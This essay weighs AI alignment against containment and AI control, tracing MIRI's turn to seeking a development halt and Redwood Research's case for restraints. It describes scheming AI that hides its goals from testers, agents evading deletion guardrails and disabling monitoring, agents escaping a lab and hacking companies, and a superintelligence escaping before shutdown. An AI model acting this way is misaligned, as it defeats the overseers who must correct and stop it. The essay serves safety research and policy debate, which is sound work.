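# Allocating safety research effort between alignment and containment

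## Alignment and containment as two uses of safety effort

AI safety research and engineering tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, and the effort can go to alignment or containment. Alignment is work on a system's motivations, so that it does not try to do harm. Containment is work on outside restraints, such as limited access, monitoring and the ability to stop the system, which should prevent harm whatever its motivations. An organisation can do both, but time and money spent on one can't be spent on the other, and the organisations most worried about advanced AI have split their effort in very different ways.

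An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. When a company has an agent write its software, the agent reads the existing code, changes it, runs it and fixes what breaks. The company wants to be confident that the agent will not slip a hidden flaw into the product. It could rely on training to give the agent motives that rule out sabotage, but nobody can yet inspect those motives directly. It could also limit how far any sabotage would get by having somebody review every change before it goes live, blocking the agent's access to customer records and making sure an engineer can shut it down. The protection from these measures depends on how the agent's abilities compare with the reviewers', which may change with the next model.

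Employers face much the same choice with their staff. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, a January 2024 essay from the nonprofit Redwood Research, points out that companies serious about security do not rely solely on hiring trustworthy people. They assume that some employee may be working for an adversary, and they limit the damage such a person could do.

The essay treats alignment and containment as two lines of defence, so that a system can cause a deliberate catastrophe only if both fail. In symbols:

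P(catastrophe) = P(the system tries to cause one) × P(the restraints fail, given that it tries)

Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in ten would sabotage the company if it could, and that the restraints would fail to stop one in ten of those agents. The risk that a given agent sabotages the company is then 1 in 100, and halving either factor lowers it to 1 in 200. The choice between alignment and containment then depends on which factor one more researcher or dollar would shrink by the larger proportion. This crude calculation leaves out accidents. The second factor also probably grows as systems become more capable, so a split of effort that suits today's models could be wrong for later ones.

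### Scheming and AI control

Scheming, in which a system behaves well under observation in order to gain power later, is the hardest case for both alignment and containment. A scheming version of the coding agent might do flawless work for months and plant its flaw only when it judged that nobody would notice. Scheming makes alignment hard to verify because, as Redwood Research argues, any good behaviour a tester sees may be an attempt to look aligned. It also makes containment harder, since a schemer will search for gaps in the restraints and may find other AI systems willing to help.

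AI control is the research programme, named by Redwood Research, that designs and tests containment on the assumption that the system may be working against it. Ordinary precautions do not need that assumption. For example, a company keeps backups in case an agent deletes a file by mistake. A control researcher tests whether the safeguards would still hold if the agent were trying to delete the file. Redwood's goal is modest in that it aims to stop a scheming AI from causing a catastrophe before its developers catch it. Redwood counts catching the AI as a success because it expects the discovery to make a shutdown far more likely.

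Researchers define scheming differently. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) defines a scheming AI as one that behaves as its developers intend when it believes they are training or evaluating it, and pursues its own goals when it believes they are not. Those goals need not involve power. The annotator guide in *SchemeArena* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires both deliberate concealment and a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power.

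Counts of scheming depend on how it is defined. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched about 183,000 transcripts of AI conversations and command-line sessions that users had posted on X, and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing discussion does not easily explain the increase. But they define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, without reference to power, and their total includes "scheming-related" behaviour that may be misaligned without being covert. In some cases coding agents got round guardrails against deleting files and users lost important ones, but none of the incidents was catastrophic. Because the incidents come from ordinary use, they are not open to the usual objection that laboratory tests are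 contrived. They are fairly good evidence that agents sometimes deceive people and evade limits, but much weaker evidence that any agent was waiting for a better opportunity to pursue misaligned goals.

### Where the distinction comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He compared the developer of an AI to an employer who wants an employee to carry out the employer's wishes, and considered two kinds of remedy. One was capability control, which *Superintelligence 13*, a summary for an online reading group, defines as avoiding bad outcomes by limiting what an AI can do. Developers might cut its contact with the outside world, limit its abilities or information, set automatic tests that trigger a shutdown, or arrange its incentives so that cooperating is in its interest.

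The other family was motivation selection, which means influencing what the AI wants. EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists four forms. Direct specification means writing out the goals or rules in full, and domesticity means giving the system only modest ambitions. Indirect normativity means giving it a procedure for working out what it ought to value. Augmentation means starting with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and making it more capable.

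Bostrom wrote about superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans in almost every field, and many readers considered confinement a stopgap for such AI. According to the reading-group notes, boxing and similar measures may only delay a superintelligence, and a careless developer may then overtake the careful one. The notes also include the caveat that this could be too pessimistic, because a restrained AI might do enough useful work to help people reach a more stable situation.

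Much of the later case for AI control applies that second thought to weaker systems. Redwood Research has in mind "transformatively useful" AI, its term for AI that can substantially reduce the risk from later systems, for instance by greatly speeding up safety research. A closely related term, early transformative AI, refers to the first systems able to speed up research greatly, at roughly human level. Restraints that would be hopeless against a superintelligence might hold against these systems, and much of the disagreement about how to allocate effort stems from whether people are picturing these systems or a superintelligence.

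The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later recast Bostrom's distinction in terms of an AI's choices in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*. In his account, an AI goes rogue when it prefers its best rogue option to its best non-rogue option. Motivation control changes how the AI ranks its options, while option control changes the options themselves by removing ways to misbehave, making them less likely to succeed, or making cooperation more attractive. For example, a company might credibly promise its coding agent something the agent wants in return for honest reports of its own faults. This counts as option control, and Bostrom likewise put incentives under capability control, but it isn't containment because it doesn't restrain the agent.

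Carlsmith's scheme also corrects the multiplication above, which assumes that a system either tries to do harm or does not. In his version, a mild reluctance to sabotage may be enough when sabotage would probably fail, but not nearly enough when it would certainly work. Motives and restraints can therefore make up for each other's weaknesses, and he advises pursuing both as far as possible. He expects option control to be most useful on earlier, weaker systems.

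In public debate, "containment" can have a broader meaning. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI, used it in an interview for Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023) to mean the ability to slow or stop any technology at any stage. By January 2026 his usage was closer to the researchers'. In a post covered in NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO*, he used it to mean setting enforceable limits on a system, and complained that the industry was putting alignment ahead of it. Although he puts containment first, he evidently still considers alignment necessary, since he also said in an interview covered in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) that a model developers cannot align should not be built.

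A halt, meaning an international agreement to stop progress towards superintelligence, belongs under neither alignment nor containment, because it acts on the people who build AI rather than on an AI system. Carlsmith also separates the two, grouping work on an AI's motives and work on its options under "safety progress" and calling the ability to hold back development "capability restraint".

### Who divides what

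The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit founded in 2000, says it was the first organisation to work on aligning superintelligence as a technical problem. It now holds that the only reasonable response to the danger is to stop AI development until somebody solves that problem. Redwood Research introduced AI control and, according to its *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, advises AI companies including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The frontier labs, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models, and they alone decide what restraints those models run under.

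These organisations have several resources to divide between alignment and containment, and they can split each one differently. The most obvious is researchers' time, though people disagree about whether individual projects can be clearly classified as one or the other.

Philanthropic money matters most to the nonprofits, which have drawn on some of the same funders. By July 2022 MIRI had received over $14.7 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and EA Forum's *Redwood Research* puts Redwood's total from the same source at over $9.4 million. These sums don't measure a split between alignment and containment, because the Redwood entry describes it as an applied alignment group and MIRI has since moved much of its effort to communications and governance. Budget was still one reason MIRI (2025) could not say in its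 fundraising appeal whether it would hire one or two more people for its communications team or many more.

A lab could employ few containment researchers and still devote a great deal of computing power to containment. An alignment experiment uses a lab's chips only while it runs, but a monitor uses them every time an agent acts, so its use of computing power grows with the agents' workload. Carlsmith expects that once trusted AI systems do the overseeing, the problems of checking too few actions, or checking them too late, will often become a matter of how much computing power a developer is willing to use.

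Containment also needs managers' attention, which outsiders cannot supply. Redwood Research thinks that testing restraints properly takes competent, well-resourced people with strong backing from the lab that developed the model. Someone with authority has to give the testers access to internal systems and accept any delay the restraints cause. OpenAI gave this kind of access when it let one employee of Redwood and one of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spend three weeks stress-testing its internal monitoring. The exercise took very little staff time, but no amount of philanthropic funding could have made it happen without OpenAI's consent.

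The safety measures a lab studies can also differ from those it puts in place. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, describe work at Google DeepMind at three stages of completion. The company has a roadmap that recommends stronger restraints as models become better at evading detection and causing harm. It has an internal prototype that reviews coding agents' work after the fact and passes suspicious cases to people, which researchers have used to analyse a million tasks. It also has a live monitor on one product, the Gemini Spark agent, so that staff can respond to problems such as unintended data deletion as they arise. More drastic measures are further off. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that companies might "at some point" need infrastructure that can cut an agent's access or shut it down in real time.

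Counting publications would overstate Google DeepMind's containment work, because its roadmap includes parts that nobody has built. It could also understate a lab's containment work, since isolating a program and limiting its permissions are old security practices that a lab can adopt with hardly any new research. A working monitor does not by itself show that a lab could handle a scheming AI. Most of the events that Google DeepMind's system flagged came from agents that had misread an instruction or were too eager to reach a user's goal, so it has mainly caught mistakes so far.

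## MIRI's path from designing goals to seeking a halt

MIRI has changed its main focus several times since 2000, but that focus has never been restraining AI systems. It first tried to speed up the development of advanced AI, then worked on giving such AI the right goals, and now mainly tries to persuade governments to halt development.

### From speeding up AI to designing its goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. In its early 2024 strategy update, MIRI explains that the founders assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality, which would have meant that safety needed no separate work. After looking into what he then called "the Friendly AI problem", Yudkowsky decided that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI took up the problem now known as alignment, which is how to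 give an AI good values.

From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk and in reasoning well, including the "rationality community". In 2013 it turned to Agent Foundations, its name for theoretical work on how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. It also tried to get the young alignment field outside MIRI off to a good start. In 2017 it added alignment projects that involved more engineering and made them its main focus. MIRI (2018) described itself as a mathematics and computer science nonprofit with "a budget dominated by researcher salaries".

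At that time, even research on off-switches could focus on the goals an AI learns. In 2016 MIRI's website carried *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a paper by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University. They sought a way to keep AI agents from learning to prevent humans from taking control, according to the World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016). An agent that earns less reward when interrupted has a reason to avoid interruption, and the paper's remedy was to change how the agent learns. A control researcher would instead assume that the agent will try to disable the switch, and would test whether it can.

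In December 2020 Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, wrote that the programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI scaled back its alignment research and spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, debating with other researchers and writing up its views. It also helped set up a shared office for other safety groups, including Redwood Research, and often steered job applicants to Redwood. Its decision not to take up containment therefore doesn't seem to have come from hostility to those who did.

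### Why MIRI expects restraints to fail

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRI's argument that AI progress will not stop at the human level, and that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, which will very likely be the wrong ones. Building such a system would then be lethally dangerous, so averting catastrophe requires an aggressive policy response. The step from wrong goals to lethal danger assumes that outside restraints won't hold.

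Yudkowsky and Soares defend that assumption in *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a smarter-than-human AI would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until people could no longer respond. Its developer might not notice when it became capable enough to escape, and by the time anyone saw an attempt, copies could be running on computers elsewhere. An off-switch would therefore help only if someone knew to use it before the AI escaped.

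Few people in the control camp would dispute this about a superintelligence, since Redwood Research designs its methods for weaker systems. Soares accepts something close to Redwood's logic for those systems. "Today's AIs are safe because, if they tried to destroy humanity, they would fail," he said in Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), an interview in Portuguese. He compared the companies' safety teams to alchemists who fit extractor fans in the laboratory, which help but do not make the elixir of immortality work. He argued that once an AI could succeed in such an attempt, nobody would get a second chance to learn from the mistake.

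MIRI therefore needs to show that the stage at which AI is both useful and containable will be too short, or yield too little, to change the outcome. Bensinger and colleagues point to the game of Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. Go shows that AI can pass through the human range very quickly, but it has fixed rules and an unambiguous winner, so it is a poor guide to how fast AI will do the same in research.

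MIRI's leaders found new support for their case in the summer of 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. These events are good evidence that a leading developer's restraints can fail against agents well short of superintelligence. They are weaker evidence that containment is hopeless, because people shut the agents down, and better restraints might have stopped them sooner. MIRI nonetheless now warns of an earlier danger. In a memo posted in late 2026, it argues that agents will likely "soon" be self-sufficient and able to operate outside human control, so a company or government could not rely on shutting them down.

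### Losing hope in alignment research

MIRI began to seek a halt when it stopped expecting alignment research to finish in time. Its doubts about restraints would not have been enough on their own, because it had held them for years while putting its hope in alignment.

In essays from 2021 and 2022, MIRI judged that humanity understood far less about how to align smarter-than-human systems than the task would probably require. It said that most of the field was either working on topics beside the core difficulties or assuming those difficulties away, and it did not exempt its own results. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, dates the public break to 1 April 2022, when Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, a new strategy of "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to "solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard".

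GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then impressed some of the staff more than they had expected and made the time left look shorter. Still, the median estimate in an autumn 2023 poll of MIRI researchers was nine years to human-level AI. At the end of the following year, MIRI (2024) concluded that alignment research, including its own, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

An early commenter on the strategy update objected that the sample was tiny. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists of the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether because they were all committed to the idea of absolute rest, and the breakthrough came quickly once Einstein dropped it. The commenter thought safety funders should back more people with their own approaches, and worried about the growing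 push towards policy work and established research programmes.

The objection makes MIRI's failure weaker evidence that the problem is nearly insoluble. It weakens the claim about timing less, because a field of 20 people with the wrong concepts can miss a deadline even if the problem is soluble. Breakthroughs that arrive suddenly are also hard to plan around. But because so few people had tried, money spent on new thinkers might have an unusually high marginal return (risk reduction per extra researcher or dollar).

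Wei Dai, a longstanding participant in these debates, argued in 2011 that MIRI was overconfident in its ability to solve AI capabilities and alignment quickly. He later thought it was probably overconfident again, this time about how hard alignment is. But he put the chance of losing most of the future's value through an alignment failure at about 50%, which he thought was more than enough to justify something like a pause. Such uncertainty about alignment can justify a halt, but MIRI also cut its alignment research, and justifying that requires something closer to confidence that the research will fail.

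Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, published her dissent in a footnote to the update. She accepted a short-term push on communications and policy but thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the longer run. She wanted more empirical researchers, and technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. She expected more from persuading lab leaders and building a scientific consensus than from regulation in the next one to three years.

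### Why a halt

MIRI had long put more hope in a technical solution, despite little progress, than in an international agreement, which it considered very hard to reach and enforce. In 2023 its hopes for alignment fell further, but an agreement began to seem more feasible because the public response to warnings of extinction surprised it. An article in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum, Senator Schumer opened by asking participants for their probability of doom.

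One way to see what MIRI did is to add a factor to the earlier formula, which took the existence of the dangerous system for granted:

P(catastrophe) = P(somebody builds a superintelligence) × P(it tries to cause one) × P(the restraints fail, given that it tries)

MIRI thinks the last two factors are close to 1 with anything like today's methods, and that research won't reduce either much in the time available, which leaves the first as the one to reduce. A campaign with a one-in-ten chance of securing a lasting halt would cut the risk by a tenth, as would an alignment programme with a one-in-ten chance of complete success. The choice between them therefore depends on which chance is larger, and both are small and very uncertain. MIRI called policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

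MIRI's aims became blunter over the following months. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, it wrote of stopping frontier development "for a very long time". A few weeks later, it said in its communications strategy that its objective was to shut down frontier development worldwide and that nothing less would prevent disaster. Its fallback is an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if governments later decide they must. MIRI's governance team has since compared four possible futures for AI governance and, according to the MIRI newsletter *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), found an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe in all of them except a halt. The comparison is weak independent evidence because the team already shared MIRI's premises, but it shows how far MIRI is from treating containment as an adequate second best.

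A MIRI employee's replies to comments on the update suggest that the disagreement with the control camp is substantive. The employee would have been "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time. If people could safely use a very capable AI for concrete tasks, the employee would have prioritized using it to stop anyone else from destroying the world with AI. This is similar to Redwood's hope of getting useful work out of restrained systems. The employee rejected the plan because they thought humans were very unlikely to be able to control the first superintelligences.

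MIRI expects a halt to end only when humanity understands these systems drastically better and can keep them away from reckless or malicious people. MIRI's staff disagree about who should gain that understanding. Soares and Yudkowsky think people with today's level of intelligence should not try to solve alignment at all. They want people to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by uploading human minds to computers, and leave alignment to the smarter humans who result. Other staff are more hopeful about ordinary researchers. One practical argument for enhancement is that a regulator would struggle to tell when AI had become safe enough to resume development, whereas enhancing people is less risky and its success is easier to recognise.

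This view has had little visible effect on what MIRI does. When commenters asked why MIRI wasn't investing heavily in enhancement, the reply was that MIRI would more likely encourage others to do so. One commenter thought enhancement by repeated embryo selection would take decades to generations, while others expected faster methods. If the slower estimate is right, the halt would have to last that long for the plan to work.

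In *robo's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, robo (2024) faulted MIRI's side of the debate for coming to politics too late. robo complained that from 2013 to 2023 people worried about AI had tried to stop others building dangerous AI by researching how to build AI. robo wrote that they had thought it gauche to ask governments to ban it, so they were unprepared when the public proved receptive. MIRI's account supports much of this criticism, though before ChatGPT MIRI had little reason to expect such a reception.

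A more recent worry is that campaigning for a stop could damage the fallback if no stop comes. In November 2026 the writer Scott Alexander criticised calls for safety-minded companies to stop unilaterally and for their employees to quit. He supports a global pause but doubts it will happen, and he thinks that without one, survival will depend on having people inside the labs who take alignment seriously. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who disagrees with him, sets out the argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. The objection doesn't apply to the international agreement that MIRI seeks, and would apply to MIRI's campaign only to the extent that it drives such people out of the labs.

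### What the money buys

MIRI's shift to seeking a halt changed what it spent money on far more than how much it spent. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, with the peak in 2020, when its team was largest. In late 2025 it estimated that year's spending at about $7.1 million, but the final figure was $7.66 million, according to its *Financial Statements*, which auditors signed off on in July 2026.

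| | 2024, spent | 2025, spent | 2026, median projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $3.25M | $1.76M | $2.3M |
| Outreach | $1.76M | $3.80M | $3.2M |
| Operations, including management and fundraising | $1.47M | $2.09M | $2.6M |
| Total | $6.48M | $7.66M | about $8M |

Research made up 65% of programme spending in 2024 and 32% in 2025. Advertising spending rose from $250 to about $350,000 in the year the book came out. The 2026 projection comes from a budget rather than accounts, so its categories may not exactly match those for earlier years.

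Even these figures overstate the alignment work, because MIRI's research is now largely about governance. The MIRI Technical Governance Team spent the summer of 2026 on questions such as how to verify what AI chips are doing and whether society would respond to warning shots, meaning smaller disasters that reveal a larger danger. MIRI (2025) says it supports "a small amount" of in-house technical alignment research but gives no figure. The communications team had roughly seven full-time employees at the end of 2025, counting Soares and Yudkowsky. MIRI thus did not adopt the proportions Thiergart argued for, although much of its remaining research is the kind she recommended, technical work in support of regulation.

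MIRI had wondered whether the people who once paid for its alignment research would pay for campaigning, and *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) is fairly encouraging. The fundraiser brought in $3.4 million against a target of $6 million. Of roughly 350 donors, 195 were new, though returning donors gave 62% of the money before matching funds. An anonymous donor then added $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, and the three sums would cover more than two years of spending at the projected rate. MIRI drew up its 2026 budget before the two large gifts arrived and has said they will let it hire more confidently, so it may well spend more than $8 million this year.

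MIRI has spent some of the money on reaching people who don't follow AI. It began a daily news service, AI StopWatch, in mid-2026, and in November it launched an advertising campaign with plans for cinemas and outdoor sites in New York. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, welcomed the investment but complained that the advertisement neither defines superintelligence nor explains why it would threaten anyone. Another reader thought it would work on the many people who already distrust AI companies. Views and sales show that MIRI has reached people, but not whether a halt has become more likely, which a donor comparing this work with a laboratory's research would want to know.

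### Is a halt containment of developers?

The agreement drafted by MIRI's governance team looks much like a set of restraints. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes to stop dangerous advances in capability while still allowing the use of today's safe applications. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes an international body to monitor AI development, enforce bans on large training runs and restrict some research. Soares wants the United States and China to treat advanced chips like fissile material, with known locations and international inspection. In October 2026 he called on governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI and favour specialised uses such as cancer research, as IBTimes UK reported in *AI Safety Leader Halts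 Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*.

Such a treaty would rely on limited access, monitoring and the power to shut things down, which are the tools a lab uses on an untrusted agent. Inspectors would also have to assume, as control researchers do, that the party they are watching may cheat. Scher acknowledges that verification would be hard, partly because benign AI work can be difficult to distinguish from dangerous work. A monitor inside a lab has much the same problem.

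But the inspectors would be up against governments and companies, whose abilities other governments and companies can roughly match. Restraints on a superintelligence would have to hold against something far more capable than the people who designed them. A halt that works makes such restraints unnecessary, because nobody builds the system. MIRI can therefore consistently have little hope of containing a superintelligence and still hope to stop people from building one.

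However, a halt needs far more cooperation than containment does. One company can restrain its own agents tomorrow, whereas a halt fails if a single capable state or company secretly keeps going. A halt also gives up the safety research that restrained but powerful systems might do, which is the benefit Redwood most wants from containment. It therefore makes sense to count a halt as a third use of safety effort, alongside alignment and containment, because verifying chips does nothing to make a lab's coding agent safer next month, and a better monitor for that agent does little to stop a rival from training a more dangerous one.

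## The case for putting more effort into restraints

Redwood Research shares much of MIRI's pessimism about solving alignment in time, but it focuses on the weaker systems that will come first rather than seeking a halt. It thinks a careful lab could use these systems safely even after failing to align them. In January 2024, Redwood argued that control deserved at least about as much investment as alignment. That would have been a large shift, because researchers worried about scheming had mostly either worked on alignment or not distinguished it from control. Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, later guessed in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* that the right split was close to 50/50, though John Wentworth replied that work which misses the main bottleneck is nearly useless.

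### The argument

Redwood's case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Alignment may fail without anybody noticing.
2. Restraints that would hold the first transformatively useful AIs need no scientific breakthrough.
3. If a lab has both defences, a scheming AI can cause a catastrophe only if both fail.
4. Restraints therefore deserve a large share of safety effort.

Alignment may fail unnoticed because a scheming model can pass for an aligned one. Redwood Research knew only one way to rule out scheming with confidence, which was to show that a model wasn't capable enough to scheme, and this stops working as models improve. Redwood thought it plausible that even ten years of research would not produce a better test. *AI Control*, a later page on Redwood's website, adds that as models get better at noticing when they are being tested, it becomes harder to check that they are trustworthy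 and more important to limit the damage if they are not.

Restraints are easier to check than alignment, because a lab can test what a model is able to do instead of having to work out its goals. People play the part of a scheming model and try to get past the safeguards. If they fail, a model that is no better at this than they are probably will too. Redwood thinks human testers have the advantage over early systems because they can keep trying, while a model may get no second chance once it is caught. It compares a lab to Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that protects huge holdings from determined thieves by constantly looking for holes in its own defences, though it thinks the lab's position is probably harder overall. Redwood guessed that once AI had doubled a lab's speed, controlling that AI would take perhaps 10% of the company's resources.

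This case depends on AIs becoming very useful before they become impossible to restrain. Redwood expects that order because the most useful tasks, such as speeding up research by perhaps 30 times, need broad competence rather than overwhelming skill at hacking or persuasion. Redwood also counts on having weaker models it can trust to help with oversight. In 2024 it was confident that GPT-4 was not scheming, and said it would be much more pessimistic if it suspected every model smarter than GPT-3 of scheming.

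Redwood Research believes that an AI without such extreme skills would struggle to get round careful restraints, but admits that it finds this part of its case hard to justify briefly. The belief comes from thinking through a great many cases, which is fairly weak evidence because the people who design a defence may fail to imagine the attack that beats it. The OpenAI agents that hacked other companies in 2026 are only a partial test, because Redwood's claim was about labs that make control a core priority. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Redwood has judged that OpenAI is only partly dealing with agents that keep disabling its monitoring.

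Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, offers another reason to favour restraints in *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, a dialogue with Oliver Habryka. Some alignment research today targets systems too powerful to restrain. If AIs will soon be more capable researchers than humans, they could do whatever humans can do about those systems now, and do it faster. This lowers the marginal return on long-range alignment work and raises the return on restraining the first AI researchers. Habryka said this was perhaps the part of the approach that frightened him most. He finds "let's make ourselves smarter first" a slippery kind of reasoning that he expects to get wrong.

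### What a second defence adds

With the coding agent's numbers, which Redwood Research also uses, adding restraints that fail 10% of the time cuts the risk from 10% to 1%. That 10% must be the restraints' failure rate when alignment has already failed, which is the same as their overall failure rate if the two defences fail independently. But one cause could make both fail. A lab in a hurry may skimp on both, or a jump in capability may make a model better both at faking good motives and at getting past safeguards. Redwood notes that better ways of overseeing AI can serve both defences, which saves effort but also means that a flaw in the method could weaken both.

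Suppose that each defence still fails 10% of the time overall, and that *c* is the chance of a cause that defeats both. If the remaining failures are independent, then:

P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × q², where q = (0.10 − c) / (1 − c)

| Chance of a shared cause (c) | Chance that both fail | Share of the second defence's benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | none |
| 1% | 1.8% | 9% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 18% |
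| 5% | 5.3% | 47% |
| 10% | 10.0% | all |

A second defence is thus well worth having even if shared causes are fairly common. But shared causes quickly account for most of the remaining risk, which changes where an extra researcher helps. With no shared cause, halving the restraints' failure rate halves the risk, from 1% to 0.5%. With a 5% chance of a shared cause, halving the restraints' other failures cuts the risk only from 5.3% to 5.1%. Working on the shared cause would then be better, for instance by getting the lab to slow down.

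Labs could also overestimate how well their restraints work. If tests put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, Redwood thinks the real figure is more like 5% to 20%, because the testers may have missed good attacks or misjudged the model's abilities. With a 10% chance of scheming, the test results would imply an overall risk below 0.1%, while Redwood's estimate would imply 0.5% to 2%. Even then, the restraints would have removed most of the original 10%.

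### Where to put the better team

Redwood Research illustrated its priorities with a thought experiment in which a lab is about to train and deploy powerful AIs and has two safety teams, one much more competent than the other. One team must make scheming as unlikely as possible, and the other must ensure that the AIs stay under control even if they scheme. When considering risk over the eight years from January 2024, Redwood would assign the better team to control, because it thinks the quality of the work makes more difference there.

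An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the better team could reduce the chance of scheming to 8% and the weaker team to 9%, while the better team could reduce the failure rate of restraints to 3% and the weaker team only to 6%. The risk is 9% × 3% = 0.27% if the better team works on restraints and 8% × 6% = 0.48% if it works on alignment. The best assignment therefore depends on how much skill lowers each number. A team can improve restraints by testing them and fixing what breaks, but it can't do the same for motives until somebody finds a way to measure them. A reliable test for scheming could easily make alignment the better place for the stronger team.

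In the discussion of Xu's post, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that the split makes little sense for research, because most research helps with both. He thought it did make sense for the plans that labs carry out, but labs had said very little publicly about those. Greenblatt replied that Redwood had meant a lab expecting dangerously powerful AI within about a year, not research in the years before. He agreed that sorting research directions into two categories is not very productive, but he would still put the better team on control when the research is aimed at a specific application. The thought experiment is therefore more useful to a lab manager close to deployment than to a funder deciding what a young researcher should study.

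### How Redwood came to work on control

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded around mid-2025, Redwood's chief executive, Shlegeris, and Greenblatt describe two years of work that Redwood did before it turned to control. Shlegeris had earlier worked on the technical research that MIRI was giving up. In mid-2021 he and his colleagues started a project on adversarial robustness, which means making a system work reliably even when someone is trying to make it fail. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to stop a language model that continued snippets of fan fiction from writing that somebody got hurt. At first all of Redwood's technical staff, about six people and then more, worked on the project. Shlegeris thinks it went surprisingly badly. It had little influence, and Redwood had to apologise for making the results sound better than they were.

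In late 2021 Redwood moved part of its effort to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Very good interpretability would largely solve the problem of verifying alignment, since a lab could look inside a model, see whether it was plotting and refuse to deploy it if so. By late 2022 Redwood had a way to score explanations of how models work, and many explanations published by other researchers scored poorly. Greenblatt had meanwhile tried to work out how very small language models choose between "is" and "was". He found a mess of small rules of thumb that he could not reduce to anything simpler. That December Shlegeris became increasingly doubtful that the work deserved so much of Redwood's effort. He and Greenblatt now think Redwood should not have done interpretability at all.

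In early 2023 Greenblatt and Shlegeris looked for problems where seeing inside a model would beat simpler methods, but the simple methods often did better than they expected. Their direction changed after a meeting where the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asked them to spend the last 20 minutes on what they would do if they had to align AIs right away. Greenblatt kept working on the question until it was nearly his full-time job. Almost every promising method the two could spell out was a way to prevent an AI from doing something, detect it or set up checks and balances. They generalised this into control research, and two or three people produced the first paper in about four months.

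That paper was finished quickly, but this gives only limited support to Redwood's claim that control is tractable. Shlegeris attributes the speed largely to luck, and the first researchers in a new field can pick the easiest problem. The failures are also weaker evidence against interpretability than they seem, since Greenblatt attributes many of them to Redwood not being very good at research at the time.

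Greenblatt also wonders whether Redwood has since overcorrected. He thinks the safety field as a whole invests too little in new and very ambitious projects. His examples include learning to read the reasoning of models that don't think in words, and predicting how training on one thing changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. Both could help people judge a model's motives. So even a leading advocate of control thinks some neglected alignment work might be an unusually good use of effort.

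### What Redwood concedes

Redwood never presented control as a full solution. It calls control without access to a model's inner workings "a fundamentally limited approach", because a large enough gap between the most capable AIs and the people and weaker models overseeing them will defeat any practical restraint. Greenblatt agreed with Habryka that control is not yet a plan for how humanity survives. It gives people a period in which they can use dangerous AIs, but they need to know what to use them for.

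Greenblatt suggested that the AIs might help to build successors trustworthy enough to take over decisions, or develop ways to align or control still more powerful systems. Or a lab and its government might use their lead to keep anyone from building such systems for a long time. He also mentioned digital copies of human minds and biological enhancement, the route that MIRI's leaders favour, but thought these would be very hard to speed up without extremely capable AI. He said it would be embarrassing to reach that point without a plan.

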